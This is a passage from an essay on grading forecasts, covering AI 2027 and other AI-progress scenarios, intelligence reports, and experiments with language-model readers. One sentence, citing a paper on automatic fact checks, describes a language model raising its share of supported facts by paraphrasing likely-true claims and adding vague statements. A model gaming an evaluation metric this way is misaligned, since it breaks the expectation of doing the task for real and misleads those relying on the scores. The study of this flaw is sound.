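Brown and colleagues found that Hamilton's advice from 1902 to 1929 had high Sharpe ratios and positive alphas. They also trained a neural network to imitate his calls, which let them study the theory without its author. According to LeCompte, the method continued to reduce volatility after 1929, but trading costs would have prevented large extra profits.

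Plain returns are the right comparison for an investor who cares only about the final sum and can ignore the swings. Testing whether Hamilton knew anything about the market's direction requires the second comparison, and a negative result on the first is only weak evidence that he didn't.

### A scenario from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, the scenario that Spicer used to test automatic extraction, is harder to grade because it is a story. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He described each year as a plausible continuation of the one before and did not attach probabilities to the scenario's sentences.

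In February 2025, Spicer graded the forecast's first three years for *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. The table has 35 predictions, two more than Spicer included in the comparison with the language model.

| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Accuracy fell as the story moved further from 2021, as is normal. Spicer considered the prediction of how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use to be among the best. Two of the worst predictions were that AI hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Spicer found only seven new chip factories for 2022 to 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips.

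Spicer used a scale that the research firm Arb had developed for grading futurists. Each prediction gets 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 means that the claim was already common knowledge, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 that it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to follow. Arb called the product of the two scores "smartness".

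Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, although the counts in the table imply 1.34 for correctness. Arb had given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

The scale rewards difficulty, as information gain does, but does not subtract points for wrong predictions. A correct prediction earns 2 × 1 = 2 points if everybody already knew it and 2 × 5 = 10 if there was no trend behind it, while a wrong one earns nothing. A wild guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore has the same expected score as a certainty. The difficulty points are also one person's opinion in 2025 of how things looked in 2021, which is the kind of rating that Tetlock and Mellers distrust. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly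 on intuition.

Others have reached similar verdicts on the same text. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than in the story, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not come. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, was by then Kokotajlo's co-author on a new scenario.

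Kokotajlo went through the text himself with the journalist Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. They counted capable AI agents in 2025 and useful assistants in 2026 among the successes. Kokotajlo had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots by 2026, and says the number is already in the billions. He admits that the agents did not come from training on video games, as he had imagined they would. He also admits that he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, but adds that his predictions about this were too vague for anyone to say how wrong he was.

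The story predicted that censorship and persuasion by AI would split the internet into separate worlds for people of different political views. Kokotajlo says he basically missed this one. Later in the interview, he thinks it's possible that AI propaganda is as widespread as he predicted and that nobody has noticed, since the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results. Writing down a threshold and a source in 2021 would have settled whether the prediction came true.

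### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a more detailed story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They included many figures so that readers could check it. In February 2026, they graded the part of the story set in 2025 (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 100% means the world is keeping up with the story and 50% means it is moving half as fast.

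| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power, the pace was 58–66%, and the authors settled on roughly 65%. The mean of the fifteen individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. The authors thought these were less informative about progress than the other predictions and chose the method with the lower result. That choice suggests honesty, but a critic or an admirer could have used another method and reported a different number from the same spreadsheet.

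One item received two grades because the published curve contained an error. The authors had predicted the length of coding task, measured by how long people need for it, that AI could complete 80% of the time. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104% as fast as a typical forecast from their model. The published curve is the better choice for judging how informative the text was, because nobody who read the text in April 2025 could have seen the model's typical forecast.

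The speed-up that AI gives to AI research raised a similar problem. After the story was published, an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The authors concluded that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they had assumed. By the end of the year it had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project says that this arguably makes the grade too harsh, because there had been real progress during 2025. The growth may have been close to the prediction, but the story also gave a size for the speed-up at the end of 2025, and that figure was wrong.

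The authors judged that their qualitative predictions were mostly on pace. One passage describes companies writing rules of behaviour for their models and training the models to follow them. The authors note that this was already true when they published it, so it was a safe prediction. In another passage, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimate that the real lead is at most two months.

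In August 2026 the same group published a new grade of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had done better. Progress did speed up in 2026, but because the list of predictions also changed, we can't tell from the two grades by how much. The largest miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group used. They believe attention has in fact grown a lot and wonder whether they should have chosen another measure. They were right to keep the miss in the results, because anyone can find a more favorable measure afterwards. They also concede that China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project, which happens in the story in mid-2026.

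The latest check, from November 2026, is partly more favourable. METR had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, so the result carries at least 4.6 bits of surprise. However, the outcome is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. In nine months, AI's effect on research went from one of the story's weakest items to one on which reality is ahead, partly because of new ways of measuring it.

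### The same scenario in other hands

People outside the group have graded *AI 2027* as well. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) comes from a consultant in Hamburg who follows 53 of its predictions, with AI agents that collect evidence every week and a person who approves each change of verdict. The count in April 2026 was:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
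| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The consultant counts 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, as going well. Excluding the 22 that are emerging or not yet testable raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. Only the last figure is based on settled outcomes, since a prediction that is on track today can still fail.

FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed more cautious estimates to the original AI 2027 project, published its *AI 2027 Update* in April 2026. The company's writer had found the story far-fetched at the time, but a year later sees an unnerving number of parallels with real events. The writer also says that a story is hard to grade because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came.

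Some of these parallels are loose. FutureSearch compares the story's leading AI company, which sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety, to the US government, which declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused certain military uses. A judge blocked that decision. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both cases, but a strict grader would call the prediction unfulfilled. A writer who looks for similarities will also not count the passages that match no real event.

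Graders can match the same event to different passages. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, an ability that emerged from general training in programming and reasoning. The *AI 2027 Tracker* matches this to a model that the story places in early 2027 and concludes that it came about a year early. FutureSearch quotes a passage set in late 2025, in which an earlier model becomes a good hacker through the same kind of training. The ability came a few months late by that passage's date. Both readings are defensible, but settlement criteria written in April 2025 would have ruled one out.

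The pace figure has caused confusion too. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the story's authors explained that a low grade for AI's speed-up of research described how fast the speed-up was growing, not what share of the predicted level it had reached. The same author noted that the leading company's valuation, which had been moving at 44% of the predicted pace in the February grading, was by then about on trend, so a grade can depend heavily on the month in which it is made.

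The authors called 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI as capable as people, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, although the story has it in early 2027. The authors therefore expected a pace below 100% on average, and a grader who treats every delay as an error is grading the story rather than their beliefs. Readers who saw only the story may have come away with the earlier date.

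### Compared with what?

Many published records of predictions have no baseline for comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and each new edition grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Few publications check their own predictions so consistently, but without baseline forecasts, we can't tell whether this result is impressive or poor. The same is true of the podcast hosts' accuracy.

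When a list of predictions is short, a single disputed verdict can also change the overall grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AI to match human abilities by 2027. Three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind, and readers of another grading, *How did Leo do*, argue both for and against that verdict. If it were overturned, the essay would have no predictions graded wrong. The scorecard does at least list in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which few other gradings do.

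*AI 2027* has a partial baseline, because other people were forecasting AI progress at the same time. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025, which the AI Futures Project cites, expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* also overestimated it. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, whereas the story's figure for the largest company was only slightly too low. So the story seems to have given readers new information about revenue but nothing useful about SWE-bench.

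*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) extends the comparison to October 2026. Most members of a panel of experts, superforecasters and ordinary people had expected AI to manage three-hour coding tasks by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters predicted that the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic would be $90 billion at the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize around 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd, a panel member whose own forecasts were also mostly too slow, considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

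Events moved at 70–90% of the pace the story predicted, so it was closer to them than the forecasts that lagged by years. But its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

Todd's evidence still doesn't measure information gain. The story gives no probabilities, and its forecasts rarely cover the same quantities as the superforecasters' do. For example, its revenue figure is for one company, while theirs is for two. Todd also compares the forecasts after a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who predicted fast progress, whether they had good reasons or were just inclined to expect it. The comparison would be simple if, in the week before the story appeared, someone had asked a few good forecasters to predict its fifteen quantities.

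## Does reading an analysis make a reader's forecasts better?

Reader improvement is how much more accurate a reader's forecasts become after reading an analysis. For *AI 2027*, a few good forecasters could have predicted the story's fifteen quantities before it appeared and again after reading it. The change in their accuracy would be the reader improvement.

This measure has some advantages over grading the author's own predictions. Nobody has to guess what probability the author meant by "likely". The questions can also cover topics the author made no predictions about. If the battery memo explains that new factories depend on a court ruling, readers can use that fact in their forecasts, even though it isn't a prediction that can be graded. The author also gets no credit for safe predictions, because readers already believed them.

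The disadvantage is that the result depends on the readers as well as on the text. Researchers have run only a few experiments of this kind. Giving readers relevant facts clearly improved their forecasts, but no experiment has confirmed that explanations from analysts or AI agents improve forecasts on average.

### Three groups of readers

The simplest design compares forecasts from a group that has read the analysis with forecasts from a group that hasn't. But almost any text on a related subject can change a forecast. It can make readers think longer, remind them how often similar projects succeed, or give them a number to anchor on. A third group should therefore read a text from another case, such as a memo about a shipbuilding subsidy.

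Suppose three groups forecast whether battery factories will add at least 10 gigawatt-hours of capacity by the end of 2029. These numbers are invented.

| What the group read | Average forecast | Brier score if the capacity arrives | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| The shipbuilding memo | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The battery memo | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

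If the capacity arrives, the battery memo's readers score 0.20 better than people who read nothing and 0.09 better than readers of the shipbuilding memo. More than half of the 0.20 improvement therefore came from reading any memo about a subsidy. The gains in bits are log₂(0.60/0.40) = 0.58 over reading nothing and log₂(0.60/0.50) = 0.26 over reading the shipbuilding memo.

The group that reads nothing is still necessary. If the battery memo's readers forecast better than the shipbuilding memo's readers, this may be because the shipbuilding memo misled people. Only a comparison with people who read neither memo can show whether it did.

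### Forty-one intelligence reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tested human readers before and after reading, without a third group. They used 41 US intelligence reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each written jointly by experts from several agencies. Lehner had earlier led the study that inferred probabilities from fourteen published documents.

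The researchers drew 105 questions from the reports and kept 99. They dropped two because nobody could settle them and four because of a mistake in handing out the questions. Of the 99, 71 had precise criteria and 28 kept the reports' vague wording. All the questions also went to an internal prediction market, where several hundred intelligence staff regularly bet points on events.

Five experienced analysts served as readers, though most questions had only two or three of them. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in this order:

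1. Their own forecast before reading the report.
2. The probability they thought the report implied.
3. The probability it implied in the light of later events.
4. Their own forecast after reading.

The reports did worse than the market. The average distance between forecast and outcome was 0.416 for the probabilities inferred from the reports and 0.302 for the market. The readers' forecasts before reading were also more accurate than the reports, with an error of 0.371.

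The market had newer information, because the questions were posted there 13 to 237 days after a report's publication, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. The lead was largest, at 0.170, for questions posted within 35 days, and almost disappeared for those posted after more than 50. When readers took later events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

Reading the reports made readers' forecasts more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the result looked different when Stastny and Lehner sorted 190 of the changes by direction.

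| Direction of the reader's change | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the report's forecast | 72 | 81 |
| Away from the report's forecast | 32 | 5 |

Readers usually moved their forecasts towards the report's conclusion, but this did not make the forecasts more accurate. When they moved away from it, their forecasts nearly always improved. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and then went down to 25%. Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers learned something from the reports' explanations of what was driving events, and sometimes used it better than the analysts who wrote the reports.

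The improvement may instead have come from readers simply becoming more sceptical. The study's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened, so anyone who lowered a forecast had about an 82% chance of making it more accurate. Of the 37 changes against the report, 32 (86%) were improvements. Scepticism could explain this if most of the 37 changes were downward, as in the example. A third group, given an unrelated report, could have tested this. If that group had also lowered its forecasts and improved as much, the improvement would not have come from the original report's content.

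### Did the readers report the text or themselves?

David Mandel, who had earlier scored the Canadian intelligence reports with Barnes, soon objected to the study's main conclusion that the market beat the reports. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019), he argues that the readers could not put their own opinions aside when they had to say what a report implied, because they had just written down a personal forecast. Similarly, judges can't fully disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should.

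Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they inferred. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of their inferences. In his view, the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts who were not trading on it.

He also calculated Brier scores for each kind of forecast.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
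|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers, before reading | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and later events | 0.238 |
| Readers, after reading | 0.150 |

By this measure, the readers working alone, before reading a report, were about as accurate as the whole market. Mandel thinks the inferred probabilities did worse because the difficulty of inferring a number from a long report added noise.

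*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) answers with an example. Suppose someone forecasts Toronto's average temperature for each month of the next year, then copies down a weather website's forecasts for the same months. The two lists will be highly correlated because summer is warmer than winter in both, but the copying is completely unbiased.

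A fairer test compares one reader's inferences with another reader's opinions, since nobody's inferences can be biased by opinions they have never heard. The average correlation was 0.43 within readers and 0.26 between them. Squaring both gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the inferred probabilities came from the readers' own views:

0.43² − 0.26² ≈ 0.12

So the bias was real but much smaller than the 0.52 suggests. Lehner and Stastny add that they judged the reports as readers understood them. If readers' own opinions led them to misunderstand a report, that would help explain its poor score but would not make the score wrong.

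This reply deals well with the correlation, but it doesn't explain why individual readers matched the market. It also makes the result depend heavily on the choice of readers. The five readers' average Brier scores for their own forecasts ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the same reports might have looked much better or worse with five other readers.

Measuring reader improvement avoids most of this dispute because it needs only the readers' own forecasts before and after. In Mandel's table, the average score improves from 0.194 to 0.150, which would be a large gain, but the second number may be wrong. Almost all the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the scores lie between 0 and 1, and with an average of 0.150 their standard deviation can't exceed √(0.150 × 0.850) = 0.357. Mandel reports 0.355, which would require nearly all the updated forecasts to be close to 0% or 100%, yet at least one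 reader answered 25%. The count of 113 improvements against 91 is safer evidence, and it leaves open whether the reports helped at all.

### Explanations of planned experiments

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all three groups, with language models as the readers. For each experiment, an AI agent explained why a planned change to a machine-learning system should improve its performance, and a forecasting model predicted the size of the effect. The forecasting model received the experiment's description alone, the description with the agent's explanation, or the description with an explanation written for another experiment. It made every forecast twice, in separate sessions.

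The 336 planned experiments consisted of 120 on small artificial problems, 72 on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, and 144 on other tables of data. The researchers could not confirm in any of the three sets that the explanations made the forecasts more accurate. The table shows the toxicity experiments, where the model predicted the change in a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting.

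| What the forecasting model saw | Gap between its two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| Description and its own explanation | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| Description and another experiment's explanation | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

The explanations made the repeated forecasts agree much more closely but hardly changed their accuracy. An explanation from another experiment had almost the same effect. This is probably because the explanations contained numerical targets, and both forecasts settled near the same number whether or not it was right. When Ning and colleagues gave the same explanations to a second model, its forecasts also agreed more, but its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202. Agreement among readers is therefore poor evidence that a text has informed them.

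The choice of the other text matters a lot. In the toxicity experiments, it came from a nearly identical run, with the same planned change but a different random starting point. The change had an effect in the same direction in both runs for 27 of the 36 pairs, so the other run's explanation was often correct too. The comparison could therefore detect only information specific to one run.

In the artificial problems, the borrowed explanation was about a different change. On one of the two outcomes measured, forecasts had an error of 0.191 with the right explanation and 0.241 with the borrowed one, a statistically significant difference. But the error with no explanation was 0.227, and the right explanation's advantage over that could have been chance. Part of its lead over the borrowed explanation may be due to the borrowed one misleading the model. A battery memo would ideally be compared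 with two texts, one about a similar subsidy and one about a less closely related topic.

The researchers also checked whether the reader had received the explanations. For the 144 experiments on other data, software had first sorted each explanation into a card with six fields, and 78 of the cards were empty. The researchers repeated the test with the full text and the second model and still detected no gain.

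### Could the reader have used good information?

If a text doesn't improve a reader's forecasts, the text may be uninformative or the reader may be unable to use it. A positive control, which is a text that the researchers know to be helpful, can distinguish these cases.

Ning and colleagues tested true and false notes on 40 additional tasks. The planned change was to add squared terms to a model, which helps if the underlying relationship is curved and does little if it is straight. The task description omitted whether the relationship was curved or straight. The true note included this information, and the false note gave the wrong answer. The average forecast error was 6.4 percentage points with the description alone, 3.8 with the true note and 8.2 with the false one.

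The forecasting model could therefore use a short, relevant fact. This makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to the model's inability to use what it read, although a strong clue is easier to use than a subtle argument. The model also relied on the false note, which made its forecasts less accurate than if it had read nothing. With the true note, the two forecasts became more accurate but agreed less with each other.

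The experiments also showed that agents rarely make complete predictions unless asked. A complete prediction had to state six things: the direction of the effect, its size, something observable along the way, the conditions under which the change should help, a result that would refute the explanation, and what would happen under an alternative. None of 60 ordinary proposals contained all six, but 59 of 60 did when the agent had to fill in a form with those fields.

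Filling in the form didn't make the agents more accurate. Among proposals that stated a direction, the direction was right in 59.6% of ordinary ones and 57.6% of those with the form. Of 111 stated directions, 109 were "improvement", so the agents did little better than someone who always expected the planned change to work. The form also asked for ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time, but they contained it in only 33 of 59 cases (56%). Asking for testable predictions makes an analysis easier to grade, but the predictions may still contain very little information.

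### Does the author know more than a reader?

*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) describes a related experiment, which compares the author's forecasts with those of someone who has seen only a summary. Six leading AI models read seven new papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Before any experiment ran, the agent that designed it gave a probability that the result would pass a threshold the agent had set. Other agents then attempted every experiment.

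The outside reader was a fresh copy of the same model. It received the paper and short descriptions of the proposed experiments, but not the agent's reasoning, its literature search or the paper's code. The agents' average Brier score was 0.192, only 0.006 better than the outside readers' score, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The agents and outside readers both did clearly better than a forecast based only on how often such experiments had passed, which scored 0.240. Averaging the probabilities of six outside readers, one from each model, gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents' score.

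The agents' extra research thus gave them no measurable advantage in forecasting. If this were true of the battery memo, a page describing the subsidy and the planned factories would be as useful for forecasting as everything the adviser had read. But Kanke points out that the experiment's design may partly explain the result. Each description had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out the experiment, so it already contained most of what mattered. A strategy memo doesn't have to be that complete. The outside readers also never saw the agents' reasoning, so we don't know whether it would have helped them. Adding a group that did see it would directly test whether reading the reasoning improves forecasts.

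### The same evidence with four readers

Using several readers reduces the dependence on any one of them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model to search for news and forecast events. They wanted to know whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at using it, so they saved the articles it found before and after training and gave both collections to four readers that could not search. The readers also answered the forecasting questions without any articles.

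The test used 797 forecasts on 230 events, many with several possible answers. Each Brier score is the sum of the errors for all the answers, so it can be as high as 2 and is not comparable with the earlier scores.

| Reader | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
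| The model before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| The model after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

All four readers did better with the second collection, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of them had no connection with the training, so this is good evidence that the articles themselves were more useful. If only the trained model had improved, it might just have learned to find articles that suited it.

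The readers' own ability made a larger difference. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It scored 0.035 better without any articles, so more than half of its advantage did not come from reading them. A grader who gives one memo to a strong reader and another to a weak reader will mostly measure the difference between the readers. If every reader sees both memos, the readers can rank them the same way even when their scores are far apart.

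Ye and colleagues tested news articles rather than arguments, and they didn't give any readers a collection of articles about an unrelated event as a control. Their results show that relevant facts help several kinds of reader forecast, but not whether an author's interpretation helps further.

### Readers who already know the content

A memo can't improve the forecasts of someone who already knows everything in it. The same memo may therefore be informative for a new minister and useless to the energy regulator. The readers in a test should resemble the author's intended audience, and anyone who publishes a result should describe the readers they tested.

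Delay causes a similar problem. Once newspapers have repeated the memo's main argument, people who never read the memo may know its content, and the comparison will understate what the first readers learned. A language model released later may have had the memo in its training data. Both groups should therefore forecast as soon as the memo appears.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem by telling readers to ignore what they know. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, they trained a small language model to write paragraphs that help readers answer related questions. During training, another model read each paragraph and gave probabilities for the possible answers, and the writer's reward was the log score of those probabilities. The writer learned to use phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Its readers were about as accurate as readers of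 text from a model trained only to be correct, but their confidence matched their accuracy much better. The researchers confirmed this with human readers.

Band and colleagues' reward measures how well readers do after reading, but not how much they improve. If readers pretend to know nothing, a memo earns full credit for saying that demand for batteries will keep growing, even though everybody already knew it. This is less of a problem for the trivia questions that Band and colleagues used than for strategy memos. Mandel's doubts also apply here, because people may be unable to ignore what they know on request. Recording readers' forecasts before they read the memo is more reliable.

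### Persuasion without accuracy

Readers are poor judges of whether a text has helped them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied written reasons for forecasts from the large tournament of 2011 to 2015. Other participants had rated how useful the reasons were without seeing the accompanying probabilities. Across 5,190 explanations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length (measured by the square root of the word count) but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, and longer explanations didn't come with more accurate forecasts. Raters also paid almost no attention to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast when the researchers considered all the features together.

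The correlation of 0.07 is low partly because luck affects the outcome of any single event. In a related sample, even a forecaster's record from the previous year had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Ratings had a higher correlation with accuracy, 0.19, in a newer experiment where readers judged how helpful each of 42,809 explanations was for revising their own forecasts. But both the 0.07 and the 0.19 concern the accuracy of the person who wrote the explanation, so neither shows that readers who felt helped became more accurate.

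A large change in readers' opinions isn't a sign of quality either. Suppose that a memo raises its readers' forecasts from 60% to 90% on ten events, and six of them happen. The readers' average Brier score gets worse, from 0.24 to

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

The memo persuaded its readers but made their forecasts less accurate overall. It would have seemed to help if it had been tested on just one of the six events that happened, no matter which.

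More material can also coincide with worse forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* found that when stock analysts used an AI tool, their reports became richer in content but their forecasts became less accurate. The drop in accuracy held under three other measures. A grader who counted the information in those reports would have rated them as improved.

### How many questions does a test need?

The improvements in these experiments are small compared with the luck involved in single events. Suppose that reading a memo improves the Brier score by 0.04 on average, and that the change varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true improvement must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of questions. That requires

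(2.8 × 0.2 / 0.04)² = 196 questions

Adding more readers for the same twenty questions averages out differences between readers, but not the luck in how those twenty events turn out. Twenty questions are therefore too few to judge a single memo unless its effect is very large. Ten memos from one ministry, with twenty questions each, would just about be enough to show whether the ministry's memos help readers on average.

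Language models make such a test practical. They can answer hundreds of questions in separate sessions, so the first answer doesn't influence the second, as it may with people. Researchers can also easily assign each session at random to the memo, a memo from another case or no memo. A smaller test with human readers could then show whether any improvement carries over to the memos' intended users.

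## Which predictions should be extracted?

A test of readers can use any questions on the subject, but someone who grades the author's own predictions has to decide which ones to count. That choice can make the same memo look informative or misleading. Suppose the battery memo contains these five predictions. The numbers are invented.

| Prediction | Memo | Baseline | Did it happen? | Information gain |
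|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for grid batteries grows | 97% | 97% | Yes | 0 bits |
| Factories add at least 10 gigawatt-hours | 69% | 40% | Yes | 0.79 bits |
| Lithium gets cheaper | 80% | 60% | No | −1.00 bits |
| A neighbouring country extends its own subsidy | 90% | 85% | Yes | 0.08 bits |
| A court upholds the subsidy | 75% | 50% | Yes | 0.58 bits |

A grader could count all five, draw a random sample, use a fixed list of questions for every author, or pick the predictions that matter most to the memo's main conclusion.

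| Policy | What it measures | Memo's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction | The text as the author wrote it | 0.09 bits |
| Random sample of two | The same, with more luck | Between −0.50 and 0.69 bits |
| Fixed list of four questions | What the author adds on topics that someone else chose | −0.05 bits |
| Predictions that bear on the main conclusion | Whether the author was right about what the conclusion depends on | 0.69 bits |

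The fixed list here covers new capacity, lithium, electricity prices and unemployment near the factories. The adviser wrote nothing about electricity prices or unemployment, so each counts as zero. Only the predictions about new capacity and the court ruling bear on the conclusion.

Extracting every claim means the grader doesn't have to judge which ones are important, but trivial claims then count as much as central ones. If the adviser had added twenty safe predictions and all came true, the share of correct predictions would rise from 80% to 96%. The average information gain would fall from 0.09 to 0.02 bits, while the total would stay at 0.45. The total is therefore the better measure for a text with many safe predictions, though it favours long texts over short ones. Fact-checkers of AI-written text face the same problem, and *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than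 Others* (2025) proposes measures that account for a claim's importance.

Drawing a random sample of predictions before the outcomes are known saves work and prevents the grader from picking favourable examples. Sampling is too noisy to judge one memo but works well for a ministry's whole output. If gains vary as much as they do in this memo, two independent predictions from each of a hundred memos would give an average gain with a standard error of about 0.04 bits.

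Fixed lists of questions are best for comparing authors, because everyone answers the same ones. Choosing predictions by relevance suits a minister who is deciding on a subsidy and doesn't care whether an adviser can forecast the price of lithium.

### Ten versions of one claim

Suppose the adviser mentions the new capacity in the summary and again in the conclusion, and elsewhere predicts three new factories, 1,500 jobs in them and a rise in exports. Altogether, the adviser gives ten versions of one claim. For simplicity, they all have the same probability and baseline, and come true or fail together.

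| | Average gain if the capacity arrives | Average gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The claim counts once | 0.09 bits | −0.26 bits |
| The claim counts ten times | 0.54 bits | −0.70 bits |

When ten of the fourteen predictions are versions of the same one, the grade depends almost entirely on one event, even though fourteen predictions look like plenty of evidence. *Core* (2024) describes the same flaw in automatic fact checks. A language model can raise its share of supported facts by paraphrasing the fact most likely to be true, or by adding vague statements that are true of almost anything. The paper proposes counting only claims that are both informative and unique.

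Removing paraphrases is fairly easy, but predictions can differ in content and still depend on one cause. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the scores of *n* predictions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they provide as much evidence as this number of independent predictions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 3.6.

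Questions that aren't duplicates can still depend on the same event. Bosse and colleagues generated questions from news articles, and their system removed duplicates. A language model then compared random pairs of the remaining questions on the same topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and found no duplicates. But 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 84 were about Atlantic hurricanes and other extreme weather, so a single ceasefire or a quiet storm season could settle many of them.

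Paleka and colleagues point out that shared causes also reward gambling. In 2023, a forecaster who saw the next US presidential election as 50/50 could pick a winner and answer every question about US politics in 2025 as if that candidate had already won. If ten questions depend on the election in this way, an honest forecaster gives each 50% and gets a log score of −1 per question. One who gambles on 90% gets −0.15 per question with the right winner and −3.32 with the wrong one, an average of −1.74. Gambling lowers the expected score, but in a large group the top-ranked forecaster will probably be someone who gambled and got lucky.

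A grader can reduce the distortion from predictions that depend on the same event by grouping them, averaging the scores within each group, and then averaging across groups. The number of groups is also a more accurate sample size than the number of predictions.

### Ten questions for financial analysts

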